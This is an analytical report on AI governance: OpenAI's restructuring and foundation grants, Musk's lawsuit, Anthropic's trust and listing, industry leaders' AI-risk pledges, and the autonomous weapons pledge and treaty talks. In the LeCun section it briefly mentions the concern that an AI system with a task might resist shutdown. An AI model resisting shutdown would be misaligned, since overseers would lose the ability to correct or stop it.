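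This is thezvi's main complaint in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argued that the non-profit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and he compared the deal to a mugger who demands all your money and lets you talk him down to half. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), defended the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the non-profit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. That is a real advantage, because under the cap it might have waited decades for money or received none. But it doesn't show that 26 per cent was a fair price for what the non-profit gave up.

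The attorney general of Delaware can enforce OpenAI's promise. The office represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and Jennings secured commitments in return for not objecting.

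Jennings obtained much firmer commitments about control than about sharing wealth. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The company must also use the principles in the Charter. But the commitments do not set an amount or a date for charitable spending.

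The foundation's independence is also limited. At the time of the restructuring, seven of its eight directors were due to sit on the company's board, though one of the seven was to leave that board within a year. And if the foundation blocks a profitable model, the value of its shares in the company may fall.

Bonta told TIME that he would not oppose the plan in court because the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's plans, listed five indicators of whether the company took its mission seriously. It also quoted Jennings's reminder that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". None of OpenAI's announcements of the 2019 and 2025 structures cites the Asilomar principles, so the structures' resemblance to principle 15 does not show that OpenAI drew on it.

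### What the OpenAI Foundation spends

The non-profit became less active after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported.

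By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, put its grants that year at about $41 million. That is about 0.025 per cent of its assets, although it had owned most of them for only two months. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the next year, or about 0.6 per cent. The foundation is not a private foundation, so it is not bound by the rule that American private foundations generally have to pay out around 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here. Its wealth is also hard to spend, because almost all of it is in shares that do not trade on a stock exchange.

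The foundation has promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and for protecting society against AI's risks. Spending it all at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. In May, Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) reported $250 million for workers and economies affected by AI, which is probably the spending closest to principle 15.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity matters just as much as its grants. The grants correspond roughly to principle 15 and the products to principle 14, and the products' benefit to humanity is hard to judge from a tax return.

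### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's purpose

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed a charity and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the non-profit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

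OpenAI's lawyers argued that its mission had not changed and that the non-profit's board still ran the company. They also said that Musk had donated without any commitment from OpenAI to stay a non-profit, and that he himself had pushed for a for-profit arm. In their account, he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

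The court therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* noted, or whether those commitments were binding. Musk announced an appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that a separate question, whether OpenAI and Microsoft had violated antitrust law, was still unresolved after the verdict.

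The case still shows why donors have trouble enforcing promises about distant gains. Musk testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. A donor who sues on suspicion may have little harm to prove, but waiting until the money has gone elsewhere may mean missing the deadline to sue. OpenAI's promise was especially prone to this problem because the company changed in stages over several years.

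### Anthropic's trust and stock market listing

Anthropic's corporate structure mainly determines who controls the company, not who receives its profits. It is a public benefit corporation too, so its board must balance shareholders' interests against its mission. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. The trust could make the company accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it does not hold a large stake for humanity's benefit.

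In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. NPR valued each founder's stake at more than $20 billion in November, so the pledges would come to at least $112 billion, about two-thirds of what the OpenAI Foundation held. The pledges are more specific than principle 15 because they cover a defined share of wealth, but they have no known deadline, the founders decide who benefits, and the public has no obvious way to enforce them.

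Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing and private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price of $83.

Anthropic's new shareholders have little formal power. The founders hold special shares with 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, concluded that public investors would have limited influence if the company put safety ahead of profit.

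The founders could be a bigger threat to the trust. NPR reported that dissolving it requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' special shares count in full in that vote, the seven could end the trust without anyone else's support. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model.

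The listing also gave everyone at the company a daily share price to worry about. Tallarita expected the price to react to costly safety decisions and investors to apply pressure. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school pointed out that the founders and the trust had agreed on delaying Mythos, but at a time when they felt ahead of their rivals. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and not bend to business pressure, but he announced no new way of sharing the company's gains.

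In one respect the listing made Anthropic's public purpose easier to enforce. In Delaware, where Anthropic was incorporated, shareholders of an unlisted benefit corporation need 2 per cent of its shares to sue over the balance between profit and purpose. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be $30 billion worth of shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. But only shareholders can sue, not the public that the company is meant to benefit, and a lawsuit would not entitle anyone to a share of the profits.

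Grandhi reported that customers billed in the United States provided 72 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that nearly 12,000 large customers provided 74 per cent. These figures leave out people who use Claude for free, but they show that the paying market was still far from "as many people as possible". There is no known documented link between Anthropic's structure and the Asilomar principles.

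### Google DeepMind's arrangements

DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 came with a plan for an ethics board but no known promise to share profits. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks failed in 2021. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The gains from DeepMind's work therefore go to the ordinary shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, except where DeepMind releases its research or tools for free.

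The ethics board was part of a private deal, so only the sellers, at most, could have insisted on it. It also came three years before the Asilomar principles, so it cannot have drawn on them. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has given a charity a large, permanent claim on its value.

### From a condition to a prohibition

Principle 23 permits superintelligence if its developers build it for the right purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 September 2025, instead calls for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute's site has shown 106,385 signatures for the statement, more than 18 times as many as for the principles.

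The statement is stricter than principle 23 about safety and public consent, but it drops the requirement of a common benefit. A company that built superintelligence for all humanity without knowing how to control it could claim to follow principle 23 but would violate the statement's prohibition. If scientists agreed that a system was safe and the public approved, the statement's conditions would be met even if a single company kept all the profits, which principle 23 would not allow.

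It also changes who judges, because a developer cannot declare a scientific consensus or public support on its own. Under principle 23, a developer can assess its own purpose, and a good purpose is easy to claim. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", almost the same phrase as in the principle.

As an intermediate step, the institute asked laboratories in a March 2023 open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Conditional wording had won over the sceptics at Asilomar in 2017. By 2025 companies were competing to build superintelligence, and the institute no longer trusted them to regulate themselves. These changes probably explain most of the move from a condition to a prohibition.

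Some people who take advanced AI seriously criticize Principle 23. Hibbard's question about whose values count also applies to the principle's phrase "widely shared ethical ideals". Blue and Hogan could also make their complaint about distraction from present harms against the principle.

The main objections to a prohibition are the harm it would do and the difficulty of achieving it. In a passage NPR quoted from his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that refusing to build the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Gadinis told NPR that he was scared himself but found it very hard to imagine AI development stopping. Neither was responding directly to the statement.

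Amodei's point about authoritarian powers is stronger against a ban in one country than against one that all major powers observe and can verify. The statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition or how anyone would check compliance. His point about lost benefits is harder to answer, because the prohibition has no end date. Researchers who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible may take decades to agree that it is safe, and in the meantime people would go without any cures it might have found. Supporters can reply that AI well short of superintelligence could find many of those cures, and that a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible.

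## What the AI company leaders who signed did later

By 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, several signers of its earlier statements were running companies that hoped to build it. The table shows which of seven statements eight industry leaders signed. "Yes" means the organisers or a news report named the person as a signer. An empty cell means only that there is no such confirmation.

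| | Research letter, 2015 | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Weapons pledge, 2018 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Pacing letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Shane Legg | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Sam Altman | | | | | Yes | | |
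| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | | | | Yes | | |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | | | | | | |
| Jeff Dean | | Yes | Yes | | | | |

The column for the principles is probably incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Musk and Dean, who led Google's AI research. It also mentions unnamed research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI, a description that fits LeCun and Sutskever. For the pledge, WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* names Musk and DeepMind's three founders, and the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) adds Dean.

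Altman attended the Asilomar conference and sat on its panel about AI and law, but his signature under the principles is unconfirmed. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, also attended, and Conn's programme lists him on panels about what could go wrong with AGI and which research might help. His signature is also unconfirmed, and a partial list of signers from August 2018 does not include him. He did sign the extinction statement and the 2026 pacing letter.

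None of the eight people in the table was among the 867 who had signed the pacing letter by name as of 28 July 2026, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list. Altman's absence is the most surprising, because OpenAI's chief scientist signed and Altman said the company had helped with the wording.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. The institute dates the letter to 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) names Musk as a signer and reports that the letter also called for independent regulators.

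*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, as reposted, quotes Asilomar principle 20, on managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and then says that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The signers used the principles as a standard and judged that the companies had failed to meet it. They blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories.

A six-month pause would have affected companies very unequally. OpenAI could not have trained a successor to GPT-4, while a company with a weaker model could have used the time to catch up. The laboratories did not pause, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

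The extinction statement followed on 30 May, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It says in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that staff checked signatures by email or personal contact. This was a sensible precaution, since the pause letter's early list had included people who never signed it.

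The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Suleyman signed as chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up he founded after leaving Google. According to the press release, Meta's leaders had not signed.

The new text made far fewer demands on these people. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that it dropped the contentious call for a pause. It also does not specify who should reduce the risk or how, whereas Principle 21 at least required "planning and mitigation efforts".

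The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes its aim as opening up discussion and making it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A short text suited this more modest purpose. Even if the head of an AI company has promised nothing, legislators can quote back to him his public agreement that AI might cause human extinction.

### Elon Musk

Musk signed a letter asking others to stop training their best models while he was preparing to compete with them. X.AI Corp, with Musk as a director, had registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced the company, xAI, on 12 July, within the six months of the proposed pause.

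Musk did not breach the letter's terms. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November and ranked it below GPT-4, so the pause would not have covered it. But xAI stood to gain if OpenAI stopped, so his signature is weak evidence that he would have accepted a pause at his own company.

On the day he announced xAI, Musk explained in an online discussion that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could. He did not think that was realistic, so he would try to build superintelligence in a good way. He expected a truth-seeking AI to be safe because it would find humanity interesting. This is a hope, and a curious system might also find it interesting to experiment on people.

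Elon Musk's later record on safety is mixed. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, potentially including his own company, xAI. The governor vetoed it. Musk had also endorsed principle 5, against cutting corners on safety standards, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only the following month.

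### Sam Altman

Altman signed the extinction statement six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race. He had already written on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

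Sam Altman did not sign the pause letter and criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune reported. The criticism has some merit, because people can disagree about whether one model is "more powerful" than another. But he did not propose a better-defined pause. He also said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have had little effect on the company at first.

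Altman made his main defence of releasing products in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay he published on OpenAI's site in February 2023. He argued that gradual releases let people and institutions adapt to AI while it is still fairly weak, and let developers learn from how people use it. This is a good argument for releasing a given model early instead of keeping it secret, but a less convincing defence of OpenAI's overall pace, because each release also pushed rivals such as Google to hurry, which left everyone with less time to adapt.

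Sam Altman's position on regulation has shifted. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. Almost two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call to pace development.

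### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis signed more of the early texts than Altman is known to have, including the principle that teams should "actively cooperate" on safety standards. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged two of its AI teams under Hassabis to compete better with other companies.

Google DeepMind released its first Gemini model that December. In October 2024 it took over the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind as a research company, was now responsible for a consumer product as well.

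He continued to ask for outside control. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with an international scientific panel like the one that reports on the climate, possibly followed by a shared research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspectorate would restrict Google too, so the proposal committed him to more than the extinction statement had, though no government was close to creating one.

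Hassabis has been unusually open about having wanted AI to develop more slowly. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that, if it had been up to him, AI would have stayed in the lab longer and researchers would have used it for more scientific work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He did not explain the change by saying he now thought AI was safer.

### Yann LeCun

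LeCun signed the 2015 letter as head of Facebook's AI laboratory. The letter ends with the statement that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today" for making AI robust and beneficial. In June 2023 he told journalists in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He also said it was ridiculous to fear that AI would take over the world. He had already said publicly that he did not sign the pause letter and disagreed with its premise.

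These remarks conflict with the letter less than they seem to. The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and much of the research it recommended concerned ordinary systems such as driverless cars. LeCun still accepts that AI should do what people want. He expects engineers to build limits into its objectives as the technology develops, much as they improved jet engines by testing them.

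He was already sceptical before the letters of 2023. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and that a machine could be highly intelligent without having it. The worry about shutdown in the 2015 research document does not depend on that drive, only on the system having a task to complete.

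LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a start-up working on a different kind of AI, but his view of AI's danger did not change.

### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever was a researcher at Google when he signed the 2015 letter, which included the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Of the five, he later did the most to make that goal his job. In July 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he became joint head of a new team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The following year, people familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to that amount.

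In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not mention safety, so the dismissal is not clear evidence of a dispute over risk. Sutskever said within days that he regretted his part in it, and Altman returned. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the safety team he had led with Jan Leike. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products.

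In June 2024 Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was superintelligence. They said its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. The company avoids the pressure to release a chatbot every few months, but it still faces the pressure of a race to superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had valued it at $32 billion.

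Sutskever has since partly revised the plan. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said he now saw more value in letting the world see powerful AI in stages, because people find it hard to imagine a system they have never used. Altman had made a similar argument in 2023.

### Explanations for the gap between words and conduct

Changed beliefs do not seem to explain much of what the five leaders did later. If a leader had stopped believing that AI was dangerous, the record should show him worried at first and relaxed later, preferably for a reason unrelated to his company's interests. None of the five fits this pattern well. LeCun was sceptical of the danger by 2019 at the latest and remained so after leaving Meta. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Sutskever all kept warning about AI while they built it. Altman's shift on licensing is the best candidate for a real change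 of belief, but it concerns how to address the danger rather than whether it exists, and he could have changed his position for political or commercial reasons.

Competitive pressure has more support as an explanation, including from Hassabis and from Musk's remark that a pause was unrealistic. Employees also describe it in their comments on the pacing letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Shantanu Jain thought each company and country had an interest in accelerating, even if doing so was bad for humanity.

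We can test this explanation by checking whether a leader accepts a rule that would also bind his rivals. Musk passed a version of this test when he supported the Californian bill, and Altman passed in 2023 when he asked for licences. Altman's 2025 testimony counts against the explanation, because a federal licence would have applied to all his American competitors. He could reply that it would not have applied to Chinese ones.

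The table gives some support to the idea that leaders sign statements that require nothing of them. Five of the eight signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of any company. Only Musk, who had no model for a pause to stop, is known to have signed the pause letter. But eight people are a small sample, and there were also honest objections to the pause letter, such as Altman's. A fairer test would be a proposed pause with a precise threshold, independent checks and the same terms for everyone, because leaders could not reasonably reject it for vague drafting.

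The three explanations can also be true of the same person. A company head might sincerely fear AI, sign a statement because signing requires nothing of him, and keep building because his rivals do. Private records from the time of each decision, especially budgets and board minutes, would help separate these motives. For example, a company that gave its safety team the promised computing power while losing customers to a rival would have shown that its concern affected its decisions.

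Altman's 2015 email shows that he already considered AI both dangerous and impossible to stop before OpenAI existed, and regarded this as a reason to build it himself. On that view, warning about extinction and racing to build AI are consistent. The reasoning is also convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company, and every competitor can apply it to the others. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, proposed a practical alternative when he signed the pacing letter. He wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved.

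## The autonomous weapons letters and the 2018 pledge

In most of the statements they signed, AI company leaders asked something of other people. The signers of the July 2015 open letter, for example, joined an existing campaign against autonomous weapons and called for a ban. Principle 18 and a letter to the UN followed in 2017. In July 2018, the signers of a pledge went further and made a promise about their own conduct.

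### The three texts before the pledge

The 2015 letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015). The signers spoke mainly as scientists, and Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics societies among them. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build chemical or biological weapons and have supported treaties against them. They also feared that colleagues who did build AI weapons would turn the public against the field.

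The signers' main argument was that autonomous weapons would spread because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or expensive materials. If one major military power developed them, the signers warned, others would follow, and mass production would make them cheap enough to reach the black market, where terrorists and warlords could buy them. The signers expected such weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They wanted to prevent this arms race through "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They did not specify who should impose the ban or promise to refuse such work themselves.

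Principle 18 repeats the 2015 letter's warning about an arms race but not its call for a ban. A government could agree that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" and still build the weapons, arguing, for example, that it needs them to deter a rival. Like most of the 23 principles, it requires no one in particular to act, and the signers made no commitments.

In August 2017 the founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They felt "especially responsible" because others could turn their technology into weapons. IEEE Spectrum described the focus on industry as an attempt to help persuade the UN to act. The founders timed the letter for the day a new group of government experts was due to start work, but the meeting did not take place because a few states had not paid their contributions.

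The founders asked the states to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid destabilising effects. They also offered their engineers' technical advice, the nearest thing to a promise in any of the three texts. They did not ask for a ban in the letter, so a voluntary code of conduct might have met their requests as written.

*Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2017) reports that Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, was the first to sign. Most of the other signatories ran small companies. The list on the Future of Life Institute's page includes Elon Musk and two of DeepMind's founders, but no founder of Google, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft.

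### The pledge, clause by clause

The text published by the Future of Life Institute opens with the moral claim that a decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". "Never" makes the claim absolute, so it would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The signers argue that if a machine decides to kill, other people or nobody will be culpable. That reason is narrower than the claim, because a law could make the officer who launches a weapon answerable for every death it causes. Toby Walsh gave a reason that would still apply under such a law, saying that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies.

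The practical objection is that these weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". The signers thought the weapons would remove the risk and difficulty of killing people and make it harder to identify the killer. For example, a government that wants to murder an exiled critic today usually has to send agents, whom the police may catch and question. A small drone that recognises the critic's face and then destroys itself would leave nobody to question. The signers also feared that one group acting alone could start an arms race that the world has no means to manage. Unlike the moral claim, these are predictions that evidence could weaken.

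The signers then call on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. They introduce their own promise with "These currently being absent", which makes it look like a stopgap. They do not specify whether the promise would still hold if governments passed a weak law. A company might argue that the pledge had then served its purpose and that it could build whatever the law allowed. The more natural reading is that the promise would continue, because the signers say that the decision to kill should never be delegated.

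The signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using such weapons. The pledge has no end date and no exception for the signer's own country or for self-defence. The signers did not define "support", the broadest word in the promise, which could cover money, parts or advice.

The 2018 pledge was the first of the institute's texts that a signer could break. The 2015 letter only asked for a ban, so a signer who later designed autonomous weapons would have been a hypocrite but would not have broken a promise. Max Tegmark said that AI leaders were "shifting from talk to action". But the pledge had no legal force, and it named nobody to check whether signers kept it. It also required little sacrifice from many signers, such as universities and learned societies, which were unlikely to manufacture arms anyway. A robot maker like Clearpath had more to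 give up.

### Four test cases

The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's press release defines them as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without anyone making the final decision.

A fully autonomous armed drone that searches an area, picks out a person and kills him without human approval meets both definitions, so a signer may not build, sell or use it. Many real drones are harder to classify. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, many have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The pledge probably does not apply if an operator chooses a truck and the software only keeps the drone on course, because a person has made the decision. It does apply if the software can switch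 to a different truck. An engineer who writes the tracking software may not know which way the customer will use it.

The pledge does not cover software that recommends targets for a human to approve, because a person makes the final decision. But suppose the software proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer. He has 36 seconds to judge whether each target is military and whether the attack would harm too many civilians, so he would probably approve most of them without checking. The example is invented, but the scale is plausible, since Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. The pledge sets no standard for how carefully a person must decide. The 2015 letter was stricter on this point, because its signers wanted human control to be "meaningful".

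The 2018 pledge leaves unclear when selling cloud computing to a military counts as supporting autonomous weapons. Renting servers to a defence ministry for its payroll does not count in any ordinary sense, but it does if the company knows the ministry is also using them to train software for such a weapon. In other cases, the company may not know what its customer is doing, and the pledge does not require it to find out. The text can be read strictly, to mean that a signer must ask before selling, or leniently, to mean that general-purpose services never count as support. This is the pledge's largest gap for technology companies, which are far more likely to sell computing power than weapons.

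Conn excludes systems that "merely defend against other weapons", such as those that shoot down missiles, because "lethal" implies killing a human. The pledge does not state this exception. The exception is clear enough for an incoming missile but less so for a piloted aircraft, which the same system might also attack. A border gun that automatically shoots intruders is defensive too, but the pledge covers it because it kills people. The 2015 letter might not, because its signers asked for a ban only on "offensive" weapons.

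### Who signed at launch

At the launch in Stockholm, Conn reported signatures from over 160 companies and organisations in 36 countries and from 2,400 individuals in 90 countries. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* (2018) gave the number of companies as 150. This may be an earlier or rounded count. It does not come from leaving out universities, because the article described University College London as a corporate signatory. Figures above 160, such as UNA-UK's 230, are most likely later counts.

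The organisations Conn named as signers were Google DeepMind, Clearpath Robotics with its division OTTO Motors, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation, the European Association for AI and the Swedish AI Society. Only DeepMind and Clearpath are technology companies. Conn did not name Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft or Google apart from DeepMind. The organisers would hardly have left such famous names out of their press release, so these companies had almost certainly not signed by then. Jeff Dean of Google signed only as an individual.

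### Objections and replies

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that they could make war less cruel, because software does not panic or take revenge and a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had made this case for years before the 2015 letter. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review of the CCW that the weapons offer big advantages and can significantly reduce the harm done in war, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

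The 2015 signers mentioned a related argument, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties on the owner's side, and the reply that it makes going to war easier. Both effects could be real. If the weapons halved the deaths in each war but wars became twice as common, the total number of deaths would stay the same.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), rejects the comparison altogether. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that she told NPR it is wrong to let an algorithm determine who lives or dies, and that better technology cannot fix this. Her position is consistent, but if the machines did kill fewer civilians, following it would mean more civilian deaths. There is little public evidence on whether they would. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always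 reveal how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

Another objection is that existing law is enough. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to choose how, and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria told the same meeting that this risks "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A stronger reply is that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where. A commander cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gain in an attack he cannot foresee. Hinds says the commander remains accountable, which partly answers the concern in the pledge that nobody will be culpable. But a court might hesitate to convict a commander for a strike he had no reason to expect.

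A ban would also be hard to enforce. An army could turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one with new software, and inspectors could not see the difference from outside. The 2015 signers pointed to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers, which they considered successful. This comparison fits poorly with their own warning that autonomous weapons will be cheap and need no special materials. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of them. A ban would not stop all these people, but it could discourage large armies from ordering the weapons in bulk, which is how the 2015 signers expected them to spread.

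An article in The Conversation (2015) supporting the letter argued that countries could still defend themselves under a ban because armies could use any defensive technology they liked. That argument covers shooting down missiles, but it is less reassuring to a general who believes that only the threat of an equally fast counter-attack will deter an enemy.

### The treaty talks

The CCW, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed at military targets alone. It has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and campaigners want another for autonomous weapons. Member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

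Experts met under the convention each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the states then set up the formal expert group that the company founders welcomed in 2017. By the time of the pledge, more than two dozen countries supported a ban, according to its organisers. China was one of them, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists it as supporting new law "on use only", which would let it keep developing the weapons.

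At the December 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to negotiate new law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, said Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a code of conduct, but the proposal got little support. The conference settled on ten more days of discussion in 2022.

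In 2023 the states asked the expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both a treaty and a voluntary code. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements in the report include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. Austria supported the report but complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing.

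The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted it to start a year of treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's objections over procedure caused several formal meetings to be cancelled.

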